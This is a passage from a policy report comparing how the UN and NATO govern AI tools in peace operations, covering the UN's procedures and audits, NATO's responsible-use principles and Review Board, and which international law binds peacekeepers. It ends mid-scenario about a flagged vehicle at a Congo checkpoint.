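In paragraph 71, the Committee requested a unified digital "vision and architecture" for peacekeeping, with tangible results and clear deadlines. Separate systems make accountability harder because an inquiry has to reconstruct what each officer saw on each screen. The Committee also noted that personnel differ widely in basic computer skills and called for training. These skills matter for human control because an officer who lacks them is unlikely to challenge a risk score.

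In paragraph 108, on defence against drones, the Committee encouraged the Secretariat to implement and update its guidelines and to start developing a framework, with a briefing on progress before the next session. It did not specify whether a person must approve each use of a jammer or whether software may trigger one automatically when there are only seconds to respond.

In paragraph 111, the Committee also said that new technology should meet the practical needs of the people who use it in the field, "with due respect for the sovereignty of host States", and that the Secretariat should consult member states and host countries. Purchases must follow the UN's four procurement principles, which are best value for money, fairness and transparency, effective international competition, and the interest of the UN.

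Consulting the host government protects consent, but the government may not speak for everyone who lives there. If its soldiers are attacking civilians, it has a reason to object to software that would reveal the pattern. People in the affected villages, who may want the warnings or fear the surveillance, are not included in these consultations. The Committee encouraged missions to build trust with local communities but did not connect this to the choice of technology.

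The Secretary-General reports back to the Committee on its recommendations, as in October 2025. If a response is inadequate, members can repeat the request, which is their main means of enforcement. They cannot withhold money, because another General Assembly committee, the Fifth Committee, handles budgets.

### The 2026 review of peace operations

Member states called for a broader review in the Pact for the Future, which they adopted in September 2024. The UN's peacekeeping and political departments led the review together, according to the United Nations Peace Operations' *Review on the future of all forms of UN peace operations*. The report is dated 22 July 2026, but the General Assembly and the Security Council received it only on 20 August. It has 15 priorities and 47 recommendations, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *UN Peace Operations Review May Struggle to Deliver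 for Africa* (2026).

When Guterres presented the review on 26 August, he put readiness and technology seventh among the changes he wanted. He said missions should close their "technology and capability gaps", according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing by the Secretary-General*. His only mention of AI in that speech concerned autonomous weapons, not the tools that missions use.

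Governments mostly welcomed the emphasis on technology. Morocco welcomed it on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement, whose members supply the great majority of peacekeepers. Egypt wanted better data analysis and situational awareness, and China wanted new technology to protect personnel. Australia called for better early warning and for faster, "safe and responsible" deployment of emerging technologies.

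The Republic of Korea's representative went furthest, saying that missions should integrate AI and data analysis into how they plan, make decisions and carry out their mandates, and offering Korean support. This would take the use of AI well beyond the Special Committee's request, which concerned the safety of personnel. It would also bring AI into the decisions for which commanders are accountable, where the UN has the fewest specific rules.

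Challenges Forum had argued in 2025 that the review needed a vision for technology that would go beyond promoting new tools and make missions champions of standards for responsible use. It considered data governance, partnerships and digital inclusion decisive for people's trust. The August speeches in the General Assembly were much more specific about what missions lacked than about such standards.

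The next steps are uncertain. Switzerland asked the Secretariat for a road map, and Germany wanted to hear about the structure for follow-up. Morocco insisted that member states should direct the process and called the Special Committee the only body that makes peacekeeping policy. The Institute for Security Studies warns that the new Secretary-General, who takes office in January 2027, may not make the review a priority. It says this has happened repeatedly at the UN and helps explain why so little came of a much-praised review in 2015.

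### The Security Council debates AI

The Security Council could impose binding conditions on a mission through its mandate, but so far it has mostly discussed AI. The Republic of Korea convened a high-level debate in September 2025, at which developing countries said they feared being left behind. On 31 December 2025, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement stressing that the use of AI must comply with international law, but they took no position on how to govern it. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, an American research institute, describes the statement as deliberately careful.

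Pytlak thinks this ambiguity is useful because states disagree about whether the Council should have any role in AI governance. She adds that the Council has a practical reason to pay attention to missions, because UN operations increasingly depend on digital systems and an attacker who breaks into one could learn where vulnerable civilians or aid workers are. For a patrol database, this danger is more immediate than most of those raised in debates about military AI.

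The Council has been more active since. It held an informal dialogue on practical uses of AI in September 2026, and a new informal expert group on technology, peace and security first met on 18 November. Six days later the Council debated the subject again. Global Issues reported that Guterres told members "killer robots must have no place in our future". The expert group may give diplomats better advice, but as an informal group it cannot give orders to a mission.

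*Aware but Unwired*, published by the NYU Center on International Cooperation before the expert group met, identifies five gaps in the Council's work. The Center's proposals correspond closely to these gaps. The last column of the table gives an example of what each proposal could mean for a peacekeeping mission.

| Gap in the Council's work | Proposed change | Example for a mission |
|---|---|---|
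| No structured access to technical expertise on AI risks | Recurring briefings on AI | An expert explains a forecast's error rate before members rely on it |
| AI is not consistently part of work on particular countries | AI risks become a regular part of country analysis | A report on South Sudan lists the AI tools in use there |
| Existing bodies struggle to establish who is responsible for AI-enabled harm | Stronger use of expert bodies to monitor violations | Experts trace the software in a drone that hit a UN base |
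| It is unclear how AI bears on Article 39 of the UN Charter, under which the Council determines threats to peace | Clarification of when AI-enabled activity amounts to such a threat | Members decide whether a campaign of faked videos calls for action |
| The Council lags behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work | More use of AI in prevention and peace operations, with safeguards | A mission tests a warning tool and reports the results |

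The expert group could help with the lack of expertise. It would help less with the other four gaps, because closing them depends on what members do with its advice. The Center thinks the permanent members would not agree to a new formal body or a separate agenda item, so it recommends adapting existing tools. It argues that the Council has most of the tools it needs but lacks the political will to change them.

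The Center considers the use of AI in the UN's own peace work a less contested place to start than the regulation of military AI, because some permanent members are developing military systems themselves. This is probably right, and the reactions to the 2026 review support it. But it is easier to agree to buy a tool than to agree on who is accountable for it, so missions could receive the software before accountability is settled. The Council could reduce that risk by asking for reports on AI each time it renews a mandate.

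The Center also believes that debates have value even when they produce no decision. Repeated use by states of phrases such as "meaningful human control" can gradually influence international law and make the opposite position harder to defend. This process is too slow for a duty officer who needs to know tonight whether she may ignore an alert.

### Rules for intelligence, drones and information in the field

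The rules closer to the field are more binding but were mostly written with people and equipment in mind. The UN introduced its policy on peacekeeping-intelligence in 2017 and revised it in 2019. Under the policy, staff may not collect information clandestinely, which means concealing what they do because it is unlawful or conflicts with the mission's mandate and principles. Those who make decisions about intelligence must be competent to do so and remain accountable through the chain of command up to the Secretary-General.

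These duties still apply when an analyst uses AI. If she forwards a false warning from a program, she and her superiors must account for it. The ban on clandestine work, however, concerns how staff obtain information more than what software infers from it. A program could combine public radio reports, market prices and road closures to work out where a militia leader will spend the night. Even if staff collected every item openly, both the militia and the government may regard the result as espionage.

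Drones raise a similar problem. Missions need the host state's clearance to fly them, as the United Nations Special Committee stressed in March, but clearance to fly does not by itself give permission to analyse the footage. A government that has approved a camera drone to check a flooded road may not expect the mission to run the footage through a classifier that counts armed men. The UN has guidelines for its drones, but this question concerns how missions use the footage after the flight.

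The UN's 2024 policy on information integrity is mandatory for all peacekeeping personnel. It covers false and harmful information about missions, so it is relevant to the work staff do with Unite Wave, a tool that transcribes and translates radio broadcasts. Personnel may not conceal activities that conflict with the UN's legal framework or peacekeeping mandates, and they should put people first and avoid doing harm. A press officer could follow these rules and still respond to a broadcast that Unite Wave had mistranslated.

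### A binding procedure for AI-generated images and sound

The June 2026 procedure is different because it assigns tasks to particular people at each step. Jean-Pierre Lacroix, the head of UN peacekeeping, approved it. It applies to civilian staff, soldiers, police, consultants and interns in peacekeeping, and to companies that produce material for them. Staff in the regional offices shared by the peacekeeping and political departments may use it as a reference.

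The UN Department of Peace Operations' central test for AI-generated material is whether someone could reasonably mistake it for a recording of real people, voices, places or events. Staff should consider that audiences vary in how familiar they are with AI, and should not use the material if the answer is unclear. This is a sensible test for missions, where many people may see a picture on a borrowed phone, without its caption.

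In practice, suppose an information officer in the Central African Republic wants a poster that tells survivors of sexual violence where to get help.

1. She first considers a real photograph, which the rules prefer. If it could put a survivor in danger, she may propose an AI-generated illustration.
2. The illustration must be plainly stylised. An AI-generated picture that looks like a photograph is forbidden here, even if the woman in it does not exist.
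3. The officer consults specialists, for example in protection or human rights. She leaves out names, features and places that could identify anyone, and keeps identifying data out of the AI model.
4. Her office writes down the risks, why an artificial image is necessary, how it will reduce the risks, and who is responsible for the content and for later changes.
5. The head of mission decides whether work may begin, with advice from communications and human rights staff where the mission has them.
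6. The head of mission reviews the finished poster before anyone publishes it. A visible label tells readers that the picture is an AI illustration and not a record of a real event.

This passes the override test better than anything else in the UN's rules on AI, because a person with authority can say no before the work starts and again before the public sees it, and usually has time to think. It also does fairly well on answerability, because the file lists an author and an approver.

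The sanctions are weak, though. Compliance is mandatory, but breaking the rules "may require corrective measures or additional training". More serious misconduct could still lead to ordinary discipline, which for soldiers is up to their own state. The provisions for remedy are even weaker. The request for permission must describe remedial measures, but someone who recognises her own village in the poster has no special way to complain.

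Some of the rules may be too strict. Trainers may use lifelike AI images and voices in simulations if they have permission, label the material clearly and distribute it only inside the UN. But in the department's flowchart, the ban on lifelike images of violence, protest and displacement has no exception for simulations. A trainer could therefore simulate an ordinary checkpoint but not an attack on a village, which is probably the scene soldiers most need to practise. Member states, which train most soldiers before deployment, may not have access to the material.

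Staff also may not repost lifelike AI material on social media in their official capacity. If read strictly, this rule would stop a mission from reposting a faked video of its force commander to expose it. The department plans to review the procedure by June 2027 and could then clarify whether such posts are allowed.

Simple technical editing, such as correcting colours or reducing noise, is allowed. A person must check automatic captions and translations in videos. A watermark that an AI program embeds in a picture does not replace a label that people can read, because the watermark can be removed or accidentally lost.

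The procedure's main limit is in paragraph 8, which says it does not address AI used for "analytical, quantitative, or data-processing purposes", or for drafting and editing text. It therefore does not cover conflict forecasts or the use of Unite Wave to analyse radio broadcasts. The rules require a label on a synthetic voice in a training podcast but not on a language model's summary of patrol reports, which may reach the head of mission the same afternoon.

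### What the auditors have examined

Internal auditors could check whether missions follow the rules and whether their software works. The UN's main internal auditor issued 487 reports on peace operations in 2025, of which 421 were investigations of possible misconduct, 56 were audits and 10 were evaluations, according to its annual report, *Activities of the Office of Internal Oversight Services on peace operations* (2026). None of the audits listed in the report has AI in its title.

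The closest precedent for auditing AI is an audit of the "smart camp" programme in Abyei and of a system for monitoring the mission's infrastructure remotely. The auditors chose these because emerging technology carries risks and the UN planned to introduce both widely. They made five important recommendations. The audit is a good precedent for AI because the auditors examined the technology before many missions depended on it.

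They also found problems with the data that any AI tool would depend on. In the Central African Republic, more than half of the indicators in the mission's performance system were missing or incomplete. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, data for many indicators were incomplete, outdated or absent, and the mission had no effective way to deal with staff who did not enter the data. These records are the UN's common planning and performance records, which staff also use to prepare fact sheets for the Security Council.

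In South Sudan, the mission documented serious human rights violations, but more than half of the cases did not reach the UN human rights office's database on time. A model trained on such a database would treat the missing cases as if they had not happened. The error would be hard to notice because any map based on the model's output would look complete.

The auditors assessed UN data in every audit in 2025 and found them reliable enough overall for their purposes, apart from the gaps they described. But an auditor can compare a record with other documents and interview the person who made it, whereas a forecasting program that runs every night usually has only the record.

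Audits are also a limited means of enforcement. The UN Office of Internal Oversight Services aims to cover critical and high risks within three years and medium risks within five, so a mission could use a tool for years before an auditor looks at it. Managers accepted all but four of the 310 recommendations that auditors and evaluators made in 2025, yet 415 recommendations were still open at the end of the year, and 46 of those had been open for more than two years. The Board of Auditors and the Joint Inspection Unit, which inspects organisations across the UN system, could also examine AI.

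### Decisions these rules leave open

Suppose the mission in South Sudan wanted to add to Unite Aware a model that rates villages by their risk of attack. Officials would follow the procurement principles and consult the government, and the UN's rules on personal data and human rights would apply where the model used information about people. None of the texts above specifies how accurate the model must be before anyone relies on it, or requires the head of mission to approve it.

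Someone would then choose the score that triggers an alert, and in doing so decide which villages bear the risk of a missed attack. None of the texts reserves this decision for a commander, so a contractor or data officer could make it during installation and think of it as a technical setting.

The duty officer could rely on the 2022 ethical principles to override a rating. But none of these rules guarantees her a minimum time to decide or access to the reports behind the rating. She also has no assurance about what happens if she sends the last available patrol to the village despite its low rating and the attack comes somewhere else.

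The texts are also unclear about software that contingents bring with them. The ethical principles are for UN organisations, but most soldiers belong to national armies. None of the texts clearly requires a battalion to tell the force commander that its drone cameras use a classifier, how often the classifier is wrong, or whether the manufacturer receives the footage.

The UN's general rules already make people accountable for results. Heads of mission answer for the protection of civilians whatever tools they use, and in March the Special Committee again called for senior leaders to be accountable for it. Some officials may therefore see little need for special rules on AI. The general rules give an inquiry someone to question after an attack, but a head of mission cannot explain an AI tool's threshold if she never knew about it, and the person who set it may work for an office in New York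 that has no authority over patrols.

Missions also have unpublished standing orders, some of which may specify who approves a model or sets a threshold. Such orders would help the duty officer, but the villagers could not invoke them because they would not know they existed.

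## How does NATO govern AI in its operations?

NATO has one set of principles for all military AI. Unlike the UN's procedure on pictures and sound, these principles cover software that analyses information, which is the kind a peace operation mostly needs. But they are brief, NATO has published little about how it checks compliance, and they matter most for systems that NATO itself owns. They do not bind non-NATO states that send soldiers to KFOR.

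### Six principles and a program for checkpoints

NATO's member states approved the Principles of Responsible Use in October 2021 as part of their first AI strategy. NATO and its members committed to applying the principles to any AI they develop or consider deploying, throughout its life. The principles do not change existing legal obligations. They serve as a baseline because some members already had their own principles.

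To see what they would require in Kosovo, suppose KFOR analysts used a program to find vehicles that smugglers are probably driving. It scores each vehicle using checkpoint records, drone images and reports from liaison teams, then sends the highest scores to soldiers at checkpoints.

The first principle, lawfulness, requires NATO and the Allies to follow national and international law when they develop and use AI, including humanitarian and human rights law "as applicable". KFOR's lawyers would have to settle which law governs a roadside stop and deal with the national laws of 33 contributing countries. If one country forbids its soldiers to keep pictures of number plates for more than a few days, KFOR can't simply store their pictures for a year with all the others.

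NATO's principle of responsibility and accountability calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. One officer should answer for the list of flagged cars and for the score that puts a car on it, and should know this before soldiers stop anyone, but the principle does not require NATO to name that officer. Its wording resembles American policy, which allows autonomous weapons subject to "appropriate levels of human judgment". *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* (Oktenli, 2026) reports that NATO expert bodies have worked with the term "meaningful human control", but that the United States rejects it. The term does not appear in NATO's six principles.

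Under NATO's principle of explainability and traceability, AI must be "appropriately understandable and transparent", and NATO or national bodies must have ways to verify it. An analyst who opens the entry for a flagged car should see which sightings raised its score, when they occurred and who reported them. The program should also record which version and threshold were in use that day, because without that record an inquiry three months later cannot reconstruct why soldiers stopped the car.

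The principle does not settle who is entitled to an explanation. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) recommends that NATO hide its sensitive AI from adversaries in a "black box", without weakening internal accountability for the systems it runs. This is sensible against Russia, but in Kosovo it would hide the system from the driver as well as from foreign spies.

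Reliability may be the most useful of the six principles for KFOR. It requires a system to have explicit, well-defined uses and to be tested within those uses for as long as it is in service. If NATO had tested the program only for smuggling, officers would have to define and test a new use before using it to pick out cars on their way to a demonstration. They would also need to test it in winter, when snow and dirt cover number plates. But the principle sets no maximum error rate, so NATO could accept a program that is wrong about one flagged car in three if someone had measured this and thought it tolerable.

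The governability principle comes closest to the override test. People must be able to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. At the checkpoint, the soldier should be able to dismiss a match after looking at the car and talking to the driver. At headquarters, someone should compare the stops with what the searches found. If soldiers have stopped one family eleven times and found nothing, something has gone wrong even though no component has failed. The principle does not guarantee the soldier enough time or information to decide, or protect him from blame if he waves the car through and it was carrying a load of cigarettes.

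The last principle, bias mitigation, requires active steps to minimise unintended bias in programs and data, including bias related to ethnicity or gender. For example, if most of KFOR's checkpoints are in municipalities where Serbs live, the uneven records may lead the program to give Serb drivers higher scores. Analysts could check for this by comparing the share of stops that find nothing in each community. The principle sets no limit on how large a difference KFOR may accept.

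Three of the six principles depend on the word "appropriate" or "appropriately". NATO also promised "appropriate" risk or impact assessments before it deploys AI. A text that covers both office software and missile defence has to be somewhat flexible, but this wording means that two officers who disagree about whether to keep the checkpoint program could both cite the same sentence to support their position.

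### From the 2021 strategy to the 2026 summit

In the 2021 strategy, the Allies aimed to set an example of responsible use and to adopt AI faster, two goals that can conflict. Since then, they have kept the principles but increasingly emphasized speed.

NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024, largely because of generative AI. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) reported that NATO released only a summary with few details. In the summary, NATO restates the six principles and calls it vital to use the new technologies, where applicable, as soon as possible. It also says that accountability in human-machine teams deserves attention, but proposes no rule.

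The revision is more specific about adopting AI than about using it responsibly. The Allies want "measurable steps" to integrate AI into their forces, through commitments in NATO's process for planning its members' defence capabilities. They also want a growing range of standards, assessment templates, review processes and good practices for responsible use. An Ally may therefore have to explain slow adoption to the others, but it probably will not have to explain why it never uses an assessment template.

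At their 2025 summit in The Hague, the Allies approved a Rapid Adoption Action Plan to bring innovations into military operations sooner. One result is an initiative to improve surveillance of the Arctic, according to a June 2026 NATO newsletter reposted as *Secretary General praises Norway’s leadership in NATO and support for Ukraine*. In *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026), NATO leaders announced that they were developing a "transatlantic warfighting cloud" and "adopting powerful AI models".

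The summit's other decisions on technology include a package to scale up innovation, a single point of contact for companies, and more than $40 billion over five years for counter-drone capabilities (NATO, 2026). NATO's overview does not mention the AI principles or any new money for testing AI.

NATO has not dropped the principles. In March 2026, Kunertova still treated the 2024 text as NATO's AI strategy, in a study that the Atlantic Council carried out with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist. But a commander who follows NATO's recent announcements would learn that she should adopt AI quickly, and would have to go back to 2021 to find how the limits are worded.

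### The Review Board and its powers

NATO's defence ministers created the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in October 2022 to help put the principles into practice. Each Ally nominates one member, who may come from government, academia, business or civil society. When the Board met in February 2023, its members included lawyers, engineers, military personnel and ethics experts, according to NATO (2023).

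The Board's duties, as NATO (2022) describes them, would affect the checkpoint program in three ways if NATO owned it.

1. The project owner would periodically complete a self-assessment of how well the program follows the principles.
2. The project team would have to comply with a certification standard for responsible AI, once the Board had issued one. This is a process standard, meaning that it sets out the steps a team must take. It could require a test on winter images without fixing the share of wrong matches that is too high.
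3. The team could use the Board's toolkits, which are practical guides to applying the principles.

These duties apply to the "NATO Enterprise", NATO's term for its own bodies, such as its commands and agencies. Allies can choose whether to use the same material for their national systems.

The certification standard was due by the end of 2023, and there is no clear public sign that the Board has issued it. In her May 2024 slides, *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO*, Nguyen (2024), an adviser at NATO headquarters, still presented turning the principles into standards, assessments and toolkits as the Board's task. She also listed the "black box" problem and the slow development of rules among the main challenges. The public summary of the revised strategy, released two months later, does not mention the Board.

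Matthew Johnson, who led the Pentagon's work on responsible AI, said in October 2024 that his team had developed a toolkit with NATO, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency — even allies*. The toolkit adapts an American interactive checklist to NATO's principles. The Pentagon put its checklist online, but the NATO version is not public. A Kosovo journalist can therefore find out roughly what kind of questions NATO's project teams answer, but can't see the actual questions or the teams' answers.

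The published description of the Board does not mention any power to refuse a system or withdraw one from service. The Board must also ensure that its work does not "raise unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly. It is therefore an adviser to the people it is supposed to check. It may still do some good, because a project owner who ignores an obvious risk in a self-assessment leaves a document that an inquiry can use, though only after the harm has occurred.

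The headquarters that uses an AI tool could presumably switch it off, the North Atlantic Council could decide by consensus to end its use, and any government could forbid its own soldiers to rely on it. NATO's principle of governability requires that deactivation be possible, but NATO has not published who in KFOR may order it or what evidence would require them to do so.

The revised strategy adds a network of test centres affiliated with DIANA, NATO's accelerator for defence innovation. These centres should be able to determine whether an AI application is safe and in line with the principles. They could measure how often the checkpoint program misreads a dirty number plate. KFOR itself would have to find out how people in a Kosovo town react when soldiers keep stopping the same drivers, because a test centre could hardly measure that.

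### NATO's systems and everyone else's

NATO depends on forces that belong to states, so which checks apply to an AI system depends largely on who owns it. The table shows how these checks would work for three systems that KFOR might rely on. The last column is partly inference because NATO has published no procedure for withdrawing an AI system.

| Owner | Example | What applies | Who checks | Who could stop its use |
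|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO | Maven at NATO headquarters | Six principles, self-assessments, certification standard once issued | Project owner, with the Board's guidance | The headquarters using it, or the North Atlantic Council |
| An Ally | Image classifier in a contingent's drones | Six principles as a political commitment; toolkits if the Ally wants them | The Ally | The Ally; KFOR's commander could disregard the output |
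| A state outside NATO | The same kind of classifier | National rules | That state | That state; KFOR's commander could disregard the output |

European law does not fill the gap for national systems. The EU's AI Act does not apply its checks on risk management, data and cybersecurity to systems that companies develop exclusively for military purposes, according to Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act leaves a gap for military AI entering civilian life*. One expert quoted in the article counters that military systems already face procurement, certification and operational standards that are mandatory in practice. That may well be true, but those standards differ between countries, and KFOR's commander may not know which ones each contingent's equipment had to meet.

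Problems arise when NATO combines results from different AI systems. Developments Today's *NATO sees a governance race in military AI* reports a NATO official's warning about two Allies that train separate models on separate images and label them differently. If the models' reports conflict, a NATO commander has no clear basis for choosing between them. In Kosovo, one country's model might classify forty vehicles near a municipal building as a blockade while another's classifies them as a market. Common rules for documenting training data and error rates would at least let the commander check which model had been trained on images of markets.

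### Peace support doctrine without a section on AI

A NATO planner would look to doctrine for advice on applying general principles to a particular kind of operation. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Military Contribution to Peace Support* took effect in March 2024, more than two years after the Allies approved the AI principles. Its summary of changes covers cyberspace, the electromagnetic spectrum and space, but not AI. No chapter or section heading mentions AI, and its list of related policies omits the AI strategy. The section on intelligence is about a page long. Yet the doctrine includes early warning among the military tasks in conflict prevention, and early warning is one of the first tasks for which a headquarters would consider AI.

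The principles do not distinguish peace support from combat either. They apply to "all types of AI applications", and in the 2021 strategy NATO expects AI to support crisis management as well as collective defence. This helps because nobody in KFOR can argue that the principles apply only to wars, but they also fail to address what makes peace support different.

According to NATO's peace support doctrine, the fundamental difference between peace support and other crisis operations is that the force carries out a political strategy impartially. None of NATO's six principles for AI requires impartiality between the parties. Bias mitigation is the closest, but it concerns unintended bias in software and data. If KFOR's staff deliberately used a lawful, accurate and well-tested program to watch only one community because most recent incidents happened there, the program could satisfy all six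 principles and still make KFOR look partisan.

The doctrine accepts that a force may have to give up tactical opportunities to protect the perception that it is impartial. A KFOR commander could cite this when turning down a program that works. The doctrine also reserves any decision to support one party over another for the North Atlantic Council, because the operation would then no longer be peace support. An alert threshold should not make the force appear to have taken sides without anyone at NATO headquarters noticing.

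Adding a page on AI to the doctrine would be fairly easy, but the page would not bind every contingent. The doctrine is guidance, and Allies can record reservations, as France and Greece did over passages on stabilisation and civilian tasks.

### Contributors from outside NATO

Contributors from outside NATO are in an even weaker position, because only "Allies and NATO" make commitments in the principles. The 2024 revision adds that like-minded partners "could co-operate" with NATO on ways to adopt AI and reduce its risks, but this invitation does not oblige a partner to test anything before its soldiers join KFOR.

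Suppose a company from a non-NATO state flies drones whose software marks suspicious vehicles, and reports the results to KFOR headquarters. If the software is wrong, the error enters NATO's picture of the situation without passing any NATO checks. If the company used NATO's own program instead, NATO could set conditions for access, such as training and a ban on other uses.

NATO could also write the principles into the arrangements under which partners join an operation, or KFOR's commander could ask every contingent to declare its AI tools and their error rates. Neither version of the AI strategy requires either step. General doctrine is not a substitute, because a partner can use it for planning without accepting any particular rule on AI. The British government, which publishes *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2017), describes it as a "useful framework" for operations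 with non-NATO nations. Whether NATO or the contributing state would be legally responsible for harm involving a partner's AI tools is a separate question.

### Can NATO regulate its members' AI?

People who have confidence in NATO's role point mainly to practical benefits. Armies that want to connect their systems have to trust each other's, and shared principles give them common terms for deciding when to do so. Johnson hoped for what he called reciprocity. If one Ally has certified a model through a process that matches another's, the second may not need to repeat the work. That would save months and give a government that cares little about ethics a self-interested reason to document its tests.

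CSIS's *Calibrating NATO’s Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support* predicted that NATO would become the global test case for military AI and would set standards for its responsible use. ICDS's *Europeanising NATO* (2026) gives this prediction some support, describing how Allies on both sides of the Atlantic began to converge on common principles. GLOBSEC's *AI and Allied Defence* proposes "responsibility by design" as a shared baseline for NATO and the European Union, although NATO prioritises systems that work together and the EU prioritises technological independence. Small countries without large AI offices probably have the most to gain from ready-made principles and checklists.

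*Navigating the AI frontier* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, argues that strong regulation of military AI is unlikely, and even less likely through formal organisations such as NATO, although civil society, academics and citizens support it. The article gives three reasons from the war in Ukraine: blurred borders with the civilian sector, the weaponisation of civilian life, and real progress towards autonomous weapons. The first two make it hard to decide what a military rule should cover, because soldiers and civilians use the same software and devices. Because of the third, governments see an advantage that they would give up by accepting regulation. The article considers behavioural steps the most feasible in the short term. Romansky (2025) traces the deadlock in global talks to similar causes, including the speed of change and states' strategic calculations.

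American policy has since strengthened the sceptics' case. ICDS argues that the Allies' agreement depended on American leadership, and that the second Trump administration has dropped many of the concerns behind NATO's strategy to compete with China. Europeans had assumed that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would continue to meet the agreed principles. The German Marshall Fund (2026) also finds that the United States and its partners have not yet adopted a foundational standard for military AI.

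Oktenli points out that NATO has principles but no thresholds, so Allies could agree fully on the principles and still apply different rules. If one Ally requires a person to authorise each engagement and another lets a weapon act alone within an agreed area, the principles do not determine whose rule governs a system they share. Oktenli suggests that the system should follow the strictest rule any participant has declared, and record which rule it applied. His proposal concerns autonomous weapons, and he acknowledges that the problem is not yet a crisis. In KFOR the equivalent would be more routine, for example two contingents that require different levels of certainty before they search a car, but the same solution could apply.

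The sceptics are probably right that NATO will not impose strong rules on its members, because its decisions require consensus and its most powerful member is moving away from such rules. But their argument applies less to KFOR. The pressures they describe come from a war for survival, in which a side that waits may lose, whereas KFOR's analysts can usually wait until the morning to check a match. As an owner and commander, NATO can also decide what its own headquarters buy, which error rates they accept and what contingents must disclose before their data enters a shared system, without regulating any member's national arsenal. So far it has published little about how it uses this authority.

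### UN and NATO rules compared

NATO has better written general rules for analysis software than the UN, because its principles require defined uses and testing throughout a system's life. The UN's 2022 ethical principles are clearer about a person's power to override a system. Outsiders can learn more about the UN's performance, because its internal auditors publish what they find in missions, while NATO relies on self-assessments by the people who run each project. The driver in Kosovo and the villager in South Sudan would get little help from either organisation's AI rules.

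| Test | UN | NATO |
|---|---|---|
| Override: can the user judge and reject the output? | Ethical principles require that people can override AI. No guaranteed time or access to the underlying reports. | Systems must be understandable and possible to deactivate. No guaranteed time, and no published rule on who may switch a system off. |
| Answerability: does a named person explain the decision and face a sanction? | Officials remain accountable for authority they delegate. A named approver only for AI-generated images and sound. | "Clear human responsibility", but no named post. The Board has no published power to refuse a system or punish anyone. |
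| Remedy: can affected people find out, correct errors, complain and receive compensation? | Data protection rules may help with personal information. No special complaint route for AI. | Nothing in the six principles. Bias mitigation may prevent some harm but gives nobody a right to complain. |

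## Which international law and military AI rules apply to peacekeepers?

NATO's principle of lawfulness refers to international humanitarian law (also called the law of armed conflict) and human rights law "as applicable". A soldier at a checkpoint needs to know which applies to her. Usually it is human rights law, which lets her shoot to kill only to protect life. If her force is fighting in an armed conflict, humanitarian law may let her attack an enemy fighter who threatens nobody at that moment. Neither has special rules for AI. Governments have agreed on several texts about military AI since 2023, but most are voluntary and none sets rules for peace operations.

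### When the law of armed conflict binds peacekeepers

The Geneva Conventions are treaties between states, and the UN is not a party to them. In August 1999, Secretary-General Kofi Annan therefore issued a bulletin on how forces under UN command must observe the law of armed conflict. Its rules apply when UN forces are in an armed conflict and "actively engaged therein as combatants", and only to the extent and for the duration of that engagement (United Nations, 1999). The rules can apply in enforcement actions and in peacekeeping operations, where soldiers may use force in self-defence.

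Peacekeepers can therefore come under these rules either when their mission becomes a party to the conflict or when a patrol defending itself is drawn into fighting with one of the parties. Self-defence alone does not bring a patrol under them. If it shoots back at bandits who have no part in the conflict, human rights law still governs its actions.

The Democratic Republic of the Congo became the main test case in 2013, when the Security Council gave the UN mission there, MONUSCO, an Intervention Brigade to "neutralise" armed groups. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL, 2013), the bulletin would apply to the Brigade's soldiers as combatants, and their opponents could lawfully target them for as long as they took part. The International Peace Institute (2014) went further, concluding that MONUSCO as a whole had become a party to the conflict, so all its military members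 had lost their legal protection from attack. The Global Observatory considered it unsettled whether the whole mission had become a party, and whether the law applied throughout the Brigade's deployment or only during active fighting.

The answer also affects unarmed staff. Under the bulletin, a peacekeeping operation's equipment is not "as such" a military objective. But if analysts at headquarters use software to find camps for a brigade to attack, the other side could argue that the analysts' drones and servers are now lawful targets.

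A multinational force that does little fighting itself might still become a party to an existing conflict. Under the "support-based approach" of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), it can do so by supporting one side's military operations. Ferraro, the ICRC's legal adviser, helped develop this approach (*The applicability and application of international humanitarian law to multinational forces*). Gill, a professor of military law in Amsterdam, objects that it rests on no legal rule and is unrealistic.

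Their disagreement matters for AI because missions often work alongside the host state's army. Suppose a classifier identifies a rebel column in drone footage, and the mission sends the column's live location to host-state soldiers who are about to attack. Under the ICRC's approach, that could be enough to make the mission a party to the conflict. Without that approach, lawyers would look mainly at how intensely the mission itself was fighting the rebels. An automatic feed carries a greater risk of making the mission a party than a telephone call does, because nobody at the mission decides each time whether to share the information.

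The bulletin does not cover KFOR, which is under NATO command. No armed conflict is under way in Kosovo, so human rights law governs KFOR's checkpoints too.

### Why human rights law binds them the rest of the time

Lawyers agree that UN peace operations have human rights obligations but disagree about why. Zwanenburg (2022), in *UN Peace Operations, International Humanitarian Law and International Human Rights Law*, compares three explanations. He prefers the explanation that customary law (rules that states follow because they regard them as binding) also applies to the UN itself. A mission is an organ of the UN, so it has the same obligations. In the other two explanations, the obligations come from the states that contribute troops and either remain with their soldiers or pass to the UN.

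Every battalion in a mission works under the same basic rules if the UN's own obligations apply, but the rules may differ between two neighbouring checkpoints if the obligations of the troops' home states apply, because those states have joined different treaties and interpret them differently. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, considers that the Covenant protects people within the power or effective control of a state's peacekeepers abroad. The United States, which has troops in KFOR, holds that the Covenant applies only on its own territory.

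According to Zwanenburg, there is now broad support for applying human rights treaties abroad where a state controls territory or its agents control a person. Soldiers who pull a driver out of his car plainly control him, but it is much less clear that they control him when a drone photographs his number plate from 500 metres up and a program adds it to a list. Much AI-assisted surveillance happens from a distance like this, before soldiers physically stop anyone.

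### One flagged vehicle under both bodies of law

At a UN checkpoint outside a town in eastern Congo, a program might compare drone footage with earlier images of an armed group's vehicles and flag an approaching pickup with four men in it. The soldiers would have about two minutes to respond.

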